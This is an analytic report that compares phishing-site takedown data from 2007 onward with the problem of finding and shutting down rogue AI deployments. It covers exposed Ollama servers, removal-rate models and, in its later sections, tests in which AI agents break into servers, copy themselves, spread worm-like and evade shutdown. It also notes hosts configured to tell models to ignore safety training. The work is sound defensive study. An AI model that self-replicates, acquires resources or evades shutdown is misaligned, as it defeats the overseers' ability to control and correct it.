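The largest count comes from *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, which maps the internet. Over 293 days, they made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. The 36% of hosts seen only once accounted for less than 1% of observations, while the 13% seen more than 100 times, about 23,000 hosts, accounted for nearly 76%. A subset of 5,000 capable hosts averaged 87% uptime and 1.8 running models each.

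The 175,108 servers were not all open at the same time. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports daily scans from February 2025 to February 2026 that found 152,137 addresses over the year, but an average of only 13,254 on a given day. About 770 new addresses appeared each day and a similar number disappeared.

Half of the addresses responded on five days or fewer, while 10.3% responded on at least 90. The mean is about 32 days, more than six times the median, so the distribution is even more skewed than that of phishing lifetimes in 2007. No one was running a general campaign to take the servers down, so these figures don't measure removal times. A home connection's address may also change, which would make one long-running server count as several short-lived ones. Daily scans miss servers that open and close between scans, much as daily zone files miss short-lived domains.

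Some of the servers appear to be decoys. In September 2025 Censys counted 21,100 Ollama hosts in a single day. More than half were in one Amazon network, and most of those ran an implausible number of other services. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) excludes these suspected decoys, which leaves about 10,600 hosts. When Censys sent two harmless questions to each of these, only 1,500 answered at least one.

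Scans also miss real servers. Censys found that more than a quarter of the servers used a port (a numbered channel) other than Ollama's default. Xu and colleagues checked only the default port, and only on IPv4, the older addressing system. The newer system, IPv6, has too many addresses to scan them all. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) found one exposed Ollama server, but it looked mainly at routers and similar devices, and it warns against concluding that few model servers are exposed on IPv6.

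It is hard to say whether exposure is growing. Xu and colleagues counted 16,059 addresses on the last day of their count, in February 2026, up 53% in a year, while Rapid7's total in November was less than half that. The two scans probably covered different populations, since China had by far the largest share in the first and Germany had the largest in the second. Sabin (2026) reported in October, in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, that Censys found a 63% rise over nine months in the exposure of AI-related infrastructure of all kinds.

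Once a scan has found a server, a defender can nearly always work out which network operator to tell, even when other details are missing. SentinelLABS could not assign 16% of hosts to a tier of infrastructure (such as a large cloud company or a home connection) or 19% to a type of network, and it describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. But Xu and colleagues matched 99.5% of their addresses to a specific network. The customer using the server is harder to identify. More than half of the addresses (57%) had no reverse DNS record, which would have given a name for the machine, and even a name often identifies only the hosting company. The operator would have to look up who was using the address at the time.

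Most importantly, finding an open server does not show that anyone is misusing it. Roughly 7.5% of visible deployments had settings that could assist fraud, data theft or similar harm, according to *Report: Open Source AI Creates Big Security Risks Beyond Tech Guardrails*, an article on the news site Techstrong.ai. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training. Such instructions suggest what an owner wants from a model, but not what anyone has done with it. Nearly half of the hosts advertised that their models could call tools, such as programs that run code, but the owners may not have connected any.

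The scans also miss every deployment that accepts no outside connections. Ollama accepts none by default, so an operator can avoid the scans by leaving that setting alone. The servers the scans find belong disproportionately to people who were careless, or who wanted remote access and did not know how to restrict it. Researchers therefore cannot estimate how many rogue deployments exist by counting open servers.

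### Which deployments an outsider can locate

| Deployment | What an outsider could find | Who is better placed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Misused account | Its effects, such as an attack or a scam message | The company that hosts the model |
| Hijacked endpoint that anyone can reach | The server itself and sometimes traces of strangers | The owner, who can check its logs |
| Hijacked endpoint reached with a stolen key | Very little, unless somebody offers the access for sale | The owner, from the bill, or the company that supplies the service |
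| Self-hosted by a willing operator | The server if it is open, otherwise only traffic that reaches victims or decoys | The hosting provider, if the operator rents the hardware |
| Agent running without approval | Traffic that reaches victims or decoys | Its developer, or the owner of each machine it is using |

Outsiders can search systematically only for open endpoints. To find other deployments, they depend on a decoy or on somebody noticing harm and tracing it back. The hardest case is still a self-hosted agent on its operator's own hardware, where even the internet provider sees only traffic, most of it probably encrypted.

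Scans can still help with agents that copy themselves, by showing where they might go next. An open model server offers an agent free computing power, and defenders can ask its owner to close it before any agent arrives. Many owners may not act, however. Xu and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of the addresses running versions of Ollama with known security flaws had upgraded by the end of the study, although many others had gone offline.

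The takedown companies' failure to share lists of phishing sites suggests that rogue AI deployments could go unrecognised even when the evidence exists. A victim may have the address an attack came from, while a cloud provider has the customer's payment record and a model company has the requests sent to its model. In 2007, one takedown company could have solved another's problem by forwarding a web address. With an AI agent, somebody would have to combine the address in the victim's log with the cloud provider's or model company's records, and neither company may know that the other has anything relevant.

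## Who removes a site, and why some notices fail

A defender who finds a phishing site and can prove the fraud still has to persuade someone else to remove it. Courts can order removal, and so can the police in some countries, but Hutchings and colleagues found that voluntary notices are far more common.

### Sending a notice

The bank or its takedown firm first decides whom to notify, based on how the phisher set up the site. If the page is on a hacked machine, the sender tries to contact the person who runs the machine. If the sender can't find that person's contact details, it asks the internet provider to pass on the message.

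The notice gives the page's address, so the recipient can open the page and recognise the fraud. Recognising the fraud was harder when phishing was new. Moore and Clayton (2008) report in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* that in 2003, complaints about copied logos, or even an unlicensed font, often worked better than complaints about phishing.

Takedown firms also adapt their notices to the recipient. One provider wants a ticket in its own system, another wants an encrypted list of addresses, and a third expects a phone call in Mandarin. The firms told Hutchings and colleagues that adapting to these preferences gets them faster service.

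No law sets out what a phishing notice must contain or punishes a company for ignoring one. By contrast, US copyright law makes a hosting provider immune from claims over its customers' material if it removes the material promptly after a valid notice. The customer can object by giving their name and accepting a court's jurisdiction. The provider must then restore the material after 10 to 14 days unless the dispute has gone to court.

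Whether a provider must act on a defamation notice depends on the country. A British provider that ignores a notice can become liable for what its customer wrote, but in the United States a notice creates no duty to remove anything. Moore and Clayton observe that British providers remove defamatory pages fairly promptly, but that the pages stay up for a long time once somebody republishes them on an American site.

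Registrars often ask for a court order even when the police request a removal. One British officer said this happened with about 80% of requests. An order takes time and money, and it has to come from a court in the right country. Requests through foreign police forces can take three months. Some agencies have threatened to prosecute registrars that refuse, or to have ICANN withdraw their accreditation. Hutchings and colleagues think such threats make registrars more likely to insist on a court order.

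The six police interviewees had removed about 119 websites per year of experience, compared with about 21,600 for the five interviewees from takedown companies. The interviewees counted removals differently, and police officers have other work, but the gap is large enough to show that the companies get far more practice. Hutchings and colleagues conclude that the police should either get better at takedowns or pay someone else to do them.

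### Faster hosts and faster banks

The same kind of notice gets very different results from different companies. In a 2007 study, Moore and Clayton compared five providers of free web space between February and June.

| Provider | Phishing sites | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 174 | 23.8 hours | 6.9 hours |
| doramail | 155 | 32.8 hours | 18.1 hours |
| pochta.ru | 1,253 | 33.8 hours | 16.8 hours |
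| alice.it | 159 | 52.4 hours | 18.8 hours |
| by.ru | 254 | 53.1 hours | 38.2 hours |

Yahoo was even faster than the table shows, because the table leaves out about half of its phishing sites, which were gone before PhishTank listed them. eBay, rather than the hosts, may have caused some of the delay at the other four hosts, since most of the phishing sites there imitated eBay, while those on Yahoo imitated many different companies.

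All five averages are below the 61.7-hour average for all ordinary phishing sites. Moore and Clayton suggest that a free host can delete an account at the first sign of trouble, while a commercial host has to worry about cutting off a paying customer.

Experience also affects how quickly a company removes phishing sites. They began to appear on alice.it in April 2007, and the company removed none of them until early May, but it was much quicker after that. Domain names ending in .hk (Hong Kong) and .cn (China) also lasted much longer in the first month that phishers used them than in later months. Moore and Clayton call this the "clued-up" effect, and attackers benefit from it if they keep moving to companies that have never dealt with them.

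How long phishing sites lasted also varied by the bank they imitated. Among banks with at least five imitations, sites copying Capital One, NatWest and Flagstar Bank lasted about 12 hours on average, while those copying Egg, TCF Bank, eGold and Citibank lasted more than four days. These averages are unreliable for comparing banks, because one long-lived site can distort the average for a bank with few imitations, and phishers may have put the imitations of different banks on different hosts.

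### Removal times for other kinds of content

If banks can speed up removals by pressing for them, content that nobody presses for should last longer, however harmful it is. Moore and Clayton tested this in their 2008 study by comparing phishing sites with several other kinds of illegal site.

| Content | Who sought removal | Sites | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on hacked machines | The imitated company | 105 | 3.5 hours | 0 hours |
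| Phishing on free web space | The imitated company | 240 | 4.3 hours | 0 hours |
| Phishing on fast-flux networks | Banks | 314 | 96 hours | 25.5 hours |
| Fake escrow agents | Volunteers | 696 | 222 hours | 24.5 hours |
| Recruitment of money mules | Volunteers, as a low priority | 67 | 308 hours | 188 hours |
| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police | 2,585 | 719 hours | 288 hours |
| Illegal pharmacies on fast-flux networks | Apparently nobody | 82 | 1,371 hours | 1,404.5 hours |

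A fake escrow agent pretends to hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive. Money mules receive stolen money in their own bank accounts and forward it to the thieves. A fast-flux network keeps changing the machines behind a domain name, so removing one machine has little effect.

The two fast-flux rows are the most useful comparison because the hosting method is the same. The pharmacies lasted 14 times as long as the phishing sites. Both were illegal, but the banks wanted the phishing sites removed, while Moore and Clayton found almost no sign of anyone pursuing the pharmacies.

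Banks ignored the mule-recruitment sites even though phishers needed the mules to get the stolen money out. Removing a site would help banks in general, but no bank could be sure that it would benefit rather than a competitor. The volunteers who did pursue the sites gave them low priority because they saw the mules as complicit.

Sites that hosted images of child sexual abuse lasted an average of 30 days, even though such images are illegal almost everywhere and most people would consider them worse than a fake login page. Of the 2,585 sites reported in 2007, 54 had still not removed the images by April 2008.

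The reports came from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline. In the UK it contacts internet providers directly and says they remove the images within 48 hours. When a site was abroad, the IWF told the police in that country and perhaps a local hotline, then took no further action. It said it was not permitted to send notices to foreign providers and would be "treading on other people's toes" if it did. The foreign police might pass the report from a national agency to a local force, and might put collecting evidence ahead of removing the images. A bank would have written directly to the provider in any country.

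### Does motivation matter more than gravity?

Moore and Clayton conclude that the requester's incentives outweigh every other factor, including the law and the hosting method. The child abuse figures show that the gravity of the content is not enough to get it removed quickly. Differences in measurement can't explain why these sites last longer than phishing sites. The phishing rows for hacked machines and free web space leave out sites that the company never learned about, but including them raises the mean lifetimes only to about 48 hours. The IWF's system checked each site once a day, which could add hours to a measured lifetime but not weeks.

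But the IWF was motivated, since it existed to get these images removed. British providers acted quickly when it contacted them, but abroad it lacked permission to contact the companies that could remove them. Moore and Clayton's closing summary fits this evidence better than their headline claim, because it gives equal weight to who is responsible for sending the requests.

Ease of proof could also explain some of the differences. Anyone can recognise a copy of a bank's website, but a provider may not know whether an online pharmacy has a licence. The mule-recruitment sites help to separate ease of proof from motivation, because some imitated real companies and others used invented ones. A real company can easily prove that a site is misusing its name. Yet in the study, the 41 sites imitating real companies lasted an average of about 382 hours, twice as long as the 26 sites using invented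 companies. The real companies usually responded by putting a warning on their own websites.

The Draper Investment Company seems to have done more. In October 2007 a gang imitated it under seven domain names, and all seven sites went down together within three days. Eight days later the gang brought back the same design under an invented name, Cronos Investment, and those sites lasted an average of 214 hours. The content was nearly identical, so it is hard to attribute the difference to how serious the fraud was. Moore and Clayton infer from the timing that the company intervened. This is one small case, but it suggests that proof of fraud helps only when somebody uses it to get the site removed.

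### Attempts to change the incentives

ICANN has tried to make registrars more responsive through their contracts. Since 5 April 2024, registrars and registries have had to act against phishing and other forms of DNS abuse when they have good evidence of it. ICANN's *Enforcement of Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse Mitigation Requirements* (2025) reports that ICANN resolved 154 investigations in the first six months, which led to the suspension of over 2,700 domain names. NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) reports that after two years ICANN had opened nearly 530 investigations and contributed to action against more than 25,000 domains.

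These numbers are small compared with the close to 16.8 million domains that Rose and Aaron (2026) estimate bad actors may have registered in a single year. But ICANN's totals don't include registrars that now act promptly to avoid an investigation. ICANN's Board acknowledged in 2024 that compliance figures alone cannot measure the overall effect, according to *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for the GAC, the committee through which governments advise ICANN.

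The totals also don't measure speed. ICANN's *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026) includes a target for reducing the time that reported domains stay up, but ICANN had not yet established a baseline. Without one, nobody can tell from ICANN's figures whether the new contracts have shortened how long phishing domains stay up.

The complaints that reach ICANN do show why some notices fail. From June 2025 to May 2026, ICANN (2026) closed 9,928 phishing complaints about registrars as invalid or unactionable and resolved 202 with the registrar. In 45% of the invalid complaints the domain was already suspended, and in another 41% the complainant had no evidence of having reported it to the registrar or registry first, so complaints were rarely invalid because the accusation was false. Half of the invalid complaints were closed in May 2026, so these shares may not be typical.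 Of the 202 complaints ICANN resolved with the registrar, 44 ended because the registrar did not have enough evidence to act.

A registrar that ignores reports risks a formal breach notice. In January 2026 ICANN sent one to MainReg, a fast-growing Bulgarian registrar, alleging that it was unwilling to investigate. More than half of the company's domains appeared to be abusive, according to *Half of registrar's domains are abusive, ICANN says* (Murphy, 2026).

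Since 2016 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has paid a takedown company to send notices about sites that imitate the British government and about phishing sites on British networks. The centre reported that the median time online for sites imitating the government fell from 42 hours to 10 within about a year. This is a before-and-after comparison, and the sites may have changed in other ways, but the drop is what we would expect from the incentives study when somebody begins pursuing sites persistently.

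### When the notice is wrong

Faster removal gives providers less time to check whether a complaint is true. Two experiments with copyright notices showed that some providers checked very little. In 2003, Oxford researchers posted an extract from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, published in 1859, on a British and an American host. They complained anonymously that it was still in copyright. The British host removed it. The American host asked for a declaration under penalty of perjury, which the researchers were unwilling to make. The next year, a Dutch group posted a text from 1871 with ten internet providers and complained about it. Seven removed it, taking between three hours and three days.

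The customer did not object in either experiment, though a real author might have. But people do use copyright notices against material they dislike. Loren (2011) describes how American broadcasters got videos from John McCain's presidential campaign removed weeks before the 2008 election.

Phishing notices leave less room for this kind of abuse, but some are mistaken. Two people whom Hutchings and colleagues interviewed called mistakes extremely rare, while several others described legitimate sites going down. A missing hyphen in a domain name can send a notice to the wrong owner, and companies have demanded the removal of their own marketing sites. When phishers hack a business's website, the host may remove all of it instead of only the phishing pages. One takedown company estimated that about 20% of hosting providers do this. Removing a hospital's whole site could do more harm than the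 phishing.

Error rates for removals are hard to find. NiceNIC (2026), a registrar, received reports about 10,314 domains in April 2026, suspended 79.1% of them and later restored 4.29% of the suspended domains. This restoration rate is a poor measure of wrongful removal. Some of the restored domains may have belonged to hacked businesses that had cleaned up their sites, in which case the suspension was not a mistake. Some owners whose domains stayed suspended may have had good grounds for an appeal but never made one.

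Critics of voluntary takedown object that it lets a private company decide what is illegal, often without hearing from its customer. The registrar easyDNS made this argument in 2013 when it refused a request from a London police unit and asked how the police could call a website criminal before a court had ruled. Defenders reply that waiting for a court would leave phishing sites up long after most of their victims had visited.

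The policy easyDNS adopted resolves much of this disagreement. It requires police to have a court order in most cases, except for imminent threats to health or safety and for phishing, malware and botnets. A provider can therefore act quickly when it can check the evidence itself, while a judge decides the harder cases. Customers would still need a way to reverse a mistake. The GAC briefing describes a proposal to guarantee domain owners a way to challenge wrongful suspensions, but the first two policy processes ICANN's community chose to begin deal with other matters.

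### Who would complain about a rogue AI?

The owner of a hijacked endpoint has as clear a reason to complain as a bank does. A company attacked by an agent also has a reason to complain, but it may lose interest once it has blocked the attack, just as the companies that only posted a warning lost interest in the mule sites. An agent that sends scam messages to thousands of people may harm each of them too little for anyone to pursue it. If an agent is running on rented machines and has not yet harmed anyone identifiable, there may be nobody to send a notice. The closest match to this last case in the 2008 figures is the pharmacy sites, which lasted eight weeks.

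Even if someone reported a rogue deployment, the hosting provider's abuse desk would have trouble judging the complaint. Registrars had a milder version of this problem when phishers began to buy meaningless domain names. A name that resembles a bank's is evidence in itself, but with a name like lof80.info, the registrar had to decide whether to break a contract with its customer on a stranger's word. Registrars did learn to suspend such names, but a hosting provider has even less evidence about a machine that serves a model. The customer renting that machine may be spending thousands of dollars a month, so a company that rents out GPUs has far more to lose from a mistaken shutdown than a free web host does.

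The complaints about fonts in 2003 suggest a way around this. An abuse desk may have no procedure for a "rogue AI", but it already handles break-in attempts, stolen credentials and false payment details. A victim would probably do better to send logs of the attack than to argue about what kind of program carried it out. This approach would not help against an agent that had done nothing visible.

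The "clued-up" effect also suggests that providers will be slowest to act on their first such notices. Model companies and large hosting providers could prepare by agreeing on contacts and acceptable evidence, and by practising with a harmless agent. Otherwise a provider could respond to its first real case as slowly as alice.it did in its first month.

### Who has a duty to act

The main legal duties concerning dangerous AI systems fall on their developers, and most are duties to report. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Neither law requires hosting providers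 to disconnect an agent when they receive a notice about it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs an agent on it usually does not count as a developer under these rules.

Hosting providers have their own duties, but these concern illegal content. In the EU, a provider that ignores a clear notice of such content can lose its protection from liability. Running an agent is not illegal in itself, so a notice would have to identify something unlawful the agent had published or done.

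The US Take It Down Act is one possible model for a stronger duty. It covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including ones made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against platforms that don't comply.

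In 2007, 72% of phishing sites were gone within 48 hours, so a 48-hour limit would have made no difference to them. It would have applied to the other 28%, which accounted for most of the exposure. But the 48 hours begin only when a valid request arrives, so the limit doesn't cover images that nobody has reported.

The Act also depends on conditions that may not hold for a rogue agent. The person in the image, or somebody acting for them, has the right to complain and can state that there was no consent. The platform can find and view the image. A similar law for AI agents would have to specify who may complain and what evidence a hosting provider must accept. It might also have to cover companies that rent out computing power, which the Act does not generally treat as platforms.

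The Act's safeguards against wrongful removal are also weak. It protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith but does not require them to offer the poster an appeal, so a platform has good reason to remove an image whenever it is unsure. A law that gave hosting providers the same incentives could lead them to shut down lawful model servers after a false complaint from a competitor.

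Hosting providers can pause a rented machine, save its memory and disk, and restart it if the complaint proves false, an option rarely available when removing a website. Pausing also preserves evidence that deletion would destroy. A law could require a provider to pause a machine quickly on limited evidence, and require stronger proof before the provider deletes anything. The customer would still lose service during the pause, which could harm people who depend on what the machine runs.

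## Sites that move, and the race between removal and replacement

In 2007, an ordinary phishing site went offline once a host or a registrar acted. Moore and Clayton analysed the rock-phish gang's sites separately. The gang had built them so that one removal was rarely enough. Defenders named the gang after the "rock" folder in which it first kept its fake pages. Its sites made up 52.6% of reports to PhishTank over eight weeks. By outside estimates, the gang sent a third to a half of all phishing email and stole more than $100 million.

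### Rock-phish and fast-flux

The gang bought short, meaningless domain names and pointed them at machines it had broken into. Each machine ran a program that relayed visitors' requests to a main server elsewhere and sent back the pages it returned. The fake pages were all on that server, which held up to 20 imitation bank sites. A visitor could reach any of these sites through any of the gang's domains and relays.

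If an internet provider disconnected a relay, the domain switched to one that still worked. If a registrar suspended a domain, the other domains kept working. Even the suspended domain could stay reachable for most of a day, because internet providers keep temporary copies of DNS records. The main servers stayed hidden because visitors' browsers contacted only the relays. Investigators could have examined a relay to see where it sent its requests, but Moore and Clayton did not try. They could tell from small differences in what the relays returned that there was more than one main server.

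The design also hid the full fraud from the people who could act. A registrar saw a domain name with no connection to a bank, and the owner of a hacked machine would find no bank pages on it. Because the gang varied the link in each email, 18,680 reports to PhishTank concerned only 421 domains and 125 machines. Moore and Clayton thought police would ignore what looked like hundreds of small attacks but might pursue a handful of gangs.

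From March 2007 the gang used fast-flux, pointing each domain to five machines for a short time and then to another five. Moore and Clayton estimated that this used up about 400 addresses a week. They considered removing the machines almost entirely impractical, which left the domain as the only realistic target. Fast-flux is still in use. In April 2025 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand warned in a joint advisory, *Fast Flux: A National Security Threat*, that many networks had a gap in their defences against it.

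The lifetimes that Moore and Clayton measured in 2007 show what the gang gained.

| What they followed | Number | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing sites | 1,695 | 61.69 hours | 19.52 hours |
| Rock-phish domains | 421 | 94.68 hours | 55.14 hours |
| Rock-phish machines | 125 | 171.8 hours | 25.53 hours |
| Fast-flux domains | 57 | 196.2 hours | 111.0 hours |
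| Fast-flux machines | 4,287 | 138.6 hours | 18.01 hours |

Half of the fast-flux machines were gone within 18 hours, slightly sooner than a typical ordinary site. But the domains that relied on them lasted more than eight days on average, so losing machines did the gang little harm.

The design may not fully explain the longer lifetimes, because some registrars were slow to act on the gang's domains until they had experience with them. The fast-flux average is also based on only 57 domains.

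### Replacing what defenders remove

Moore and Clayton compared the number of relay machines the gang lost each day with the number it added. The two tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.740. Moore and Clayton suggest that the gang had automated the replacement of machines. For domains the correlation was only 0.340, which suggests that somebody chose and bought them by hand. The gang kept buying new domains while old ones still worked, probably because spam filters start blocking a name after a while.

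Defenders were less organised. The number of domains that went down each day had almost no correlation with the number of machines that did (0.142), and Moore and Clayton conclude that registrars and internet providers were hardly cooperating. Daily counts could miss some cooperation, since a registrar might act on a joint notice within a day and an internet provider within a week. But Moore and Clayton also heard off the record that banks tended not to worry about a rock-phish site until the gang's emails mentioned their own brand, even though each site imitated many banks. All of the gang's sites failed together only once, when every machine that answered DNS queries for its domains stopped working.

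As long as the gang kept adding machines, removals could reduce the number online but not bring it to zero. The number online at any time is roughly the number added per day multiplied by the mean lifetime in days. The gang used 125 relays in 56 days, or about 2.2 a day, and they lasted 7.2 days on average, so about 16 should have been online at once. Moore and Clayton counted between 2 and 22. The same calculation for domains gives about 30, and they counted between 1 and 75. Halving the mean lifetime would have halved the number online, unless the gang responded by adding machines twice as fast.

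An agent program that runs on several cheap machines and sends its requests to one model is structured much like the gang's network, with the copies of the program as the relays and the model as the main server. Deleting one copy therefore achieves little. If the model belongs to a commercial provider, that provider can cut off every copy at once, which no legitimate company could do to the gang's main servers. If the operator runs the model privately, someone has to examine one of the machines to see where its requests go. Any control channel can also move, or sit on a public service, like the wiki that OpenAI's agents used.

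### When copies start new copies

The rock-phish relays did not create new relays. If an agent could copy itself, the number of new copies would depend on how many were already running. Removal could then eliminate every copy, but only if it outpaced the copying.

If each live copy starts new copies at a constant rate, *r*, the average number a copy starts in its lifetime is *r* multiplied by the mean lifetime. For example, a copy that lasts 60 hours and starts a new one every 30 hours leaves two behind. The population tends to grow if the average is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, because each generation is then smaller than the one before. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number and use it to judge whether an outbreak will spread.

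Nobody has measured how long self-copying agents last on the open internet, so this calculation uses the lognormal fit to the lifetimes of ordinary phishing sites in 2007. The fit has a mean of 59.6 hours, close to the measured mean of 61.7 hours. At that speed of removal, the population shrinks only if each copy starts fewer than one new copy every 59.6 hours, or about 2.5 days. This break-even time always equals the mean lifetime, so the effect of faster removal is easy to calculate.

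| Change to the 2007 removal times | Break-even time between copies |
|---|---|
| No change | 59.6 hours |
| The half that went soonest now go instantly | 55.3 hours |
| Nothing lasts longer than a week | 41.7 hours |
| Nothing lasts longer than 72 hours | 30.2 hours |
| Nothing lasts longer than 24 hours | 16.2 hours |

Instantly removing half the copies cuts the mean time online by only 4.2 hours, because that half accounted for just 7% of the total time online. A firm 72-hour limit cuts the mean roughly in half and requires earlier action against only about one copy in five. Speeding up the slow removals therefore does far more than lowering the median to push the population below the break-even point.

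The advantage of a deadline shrinks when copying is well above the break-even rate. If each copy starts one new copy a day on average, the population doubles about every 1.9 days under the 2007 removal times. The 72-hour limit would lengthen the doubling time to 3.1 days, and instantly removing half the copies would lengthen it to 2.8 days, so the two measures would be almost equally useful. At one new copy an hour, the limit would have almost no effect, because nearly all the copying would come from copies only a few hours old. Instantly removing half would roughly halve the growth rate, but the population would still double in under an hour and a half.

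Luck also matters a lot while there are few copies. At twice the break-even rate, a population that starts from a single copy still has about a 73% chance of dying out, because most copies disappear within a day or so and may produce no new ones. Defenders could see several outbreaks die out and wrongly conclude that their removals were fast enough to stop the next one.

### How far to trust the calculation

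The model assumes that removals are independent. In practice, a provider that recognises one copy may search its network and remove the rest the same afternoon, which would help defenders a great deal. But defenders can be worse off if copies cluster on machines where removal is slow. Suppose 90% of suitable machines lose a copy after a day on average and the other 10% after 16 days. The overall mean is 2.5 days, which matches the phishing fit. If copies land on machines at random, the break-even time is also 2.5 days. But if copies on the slow machines mostly spread to other slow machines, perhaps because they belong to the same neglectful provider, that group can sustain itself if each copy makes a new one about every 16 days, which an average across all providers would hide.

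The model also assumes an endless supply of machines. In reality, growth would slow as copies ran out of places to go. If copies spread at twice the break-even rate, the population would level off once they occupied half of the suitable machines, provided that each machine was open to attack again after a removal. If owners also fixed the weakness when they removed a copy, the supply of suitable machines would shrink and the population would eventually collapse.

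The lifetimes borrowed from phishing sites are probably too short because they are counted from the first report. Counting from the first spam email in the 2008 data gave a mean of 134 hours. At that mean, one new copy every five and a half days would be enough to keep a population going. An agent that nobody reports could last even longer. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder.

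Finally, somebody may keep launching new copies. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about cybercriminals using agents to automate known attacks than about AI acting on its own. A criminal who starts one copy a day would keep about 2.5 running under the 2007 removal times, even if the copies never multiplied. If each copy also made an average of half a new copy before it was removed, the number would settle at about 5. Even if defenders removed copies faster than they multiplied, they would still have to find the criminal to stop the new launches.

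### What AI systems have managed in tests

Researchers began measuring the separate skills before any system could combine them. In 2024 METR described the threat of rogue replication, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. The next year Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tests that covers obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, copying onto new machines and staying there. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists tasks such as opening a cloud account and fooling a simple identity check. One task tests whether an agent can copy itself across a network and whether the copy can do the same. Black and colleagues tested five leading models and found that none then posed a credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded on many components and were improving quickly.

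Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested the whole process in an easier setting, where the agent already had access to the target machine. Eleven of the 32 systems produced a working copy at least once in ten attempts. The smallest successful model had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer.

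In 2026, Air and colleagues removed the head start by requiring each agent to break into a vulnerable server and set up a working model there. Excluding refusals, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. The success rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. These closed models could not copy their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model instead. The open-weight models did copy themselves, and the best, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of attempts.

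Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started from a single instruction and spread to three more machines, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was ready to continue when the researchers stopped the experiment. Jeffrey Ladish, one of the researchers, said that the world was rapidly nearing a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", according to Landymore in *Be Fruitful and Multiply*.

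The timing seems to put such an agent far beyond the break-even rate, but it measures only how long copying takes once a suitable victim is available. The researchers told the agent which server to attack. Each server had one simple weakness and no defensive software, and it held login details that real web applications rarely expose. Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with GPUs, which they did not test. Copying also succeeded less often further along the chain. With the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 19% of attempts produced a first copy. When the researchers started from a successful earlier copy, 9% of attempts produced a second and 6% a third. With one attempt per stage, only about one chain in a thousand would reach a third copy. However, an agent on the open internet could try many targets and would need only some attempts to succeed.

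*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring a rate of spread. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. Earlier worms such as WannaCry, which spread worldwide in 2017, relied on a fixed set of software flaws, so patching those flaws stopped them. Guan and colleagues built a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine. In 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses, it gained control of an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The longest chain of copies was seven generations long. The worm also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training ended.

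Growth from one copy to about 21 in a week works out at one new copy per live copy about every 55 hours. This is close to the break-even time under the 2007 removal times. It probably understates how fast the worm spreads at first, because by the end the worm had copied itself to nearly every machine it could control. But scanning a network of 33 weak machines is much easier than searching the internet, and nobody was defending the network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the standard measures still block the worm's routes: dividing a network into separate parts, revoking credentials, isolating infected machines and patching. It also notes that Guan and colleagues made no attempt to hide the worm, so the results are little help in estimating how long it would escape notice.

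In October, two researchers at Anthropic studied much cheaper hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). They looked at whether models could spread across internet-connected household devices such as Android TV boxes. A 9-billion-parameter model got another model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the copying steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, completed the sequence, reaching all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

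Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that the devices in this test were emulated and had a maintenance connection that required no password, which is why Zhou and Freeman call the results an upper bound. They also wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, GLM-5.2 spread copies of a model with 8 billion parameters rather than copies of itself. The copies were therefore less capable than GLM-5.2. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2's performance on the test by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

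They expect a population on such devices to double over a period of days. If each copy starts a new one at the break-even rate of once every 59.6 hours, a population that nobody interferes with doubles every 1.7 days. If the true doubling time were three or four days, removing copies as fast as ordinary phishing sites were removed in 2007 would shrink the population. But the fast-flux machines, which defenders mostly ignored, lasted 138.6 hours on average. If copies lasted that long on average, a population that would otherwise double in less than four days would keep growing.

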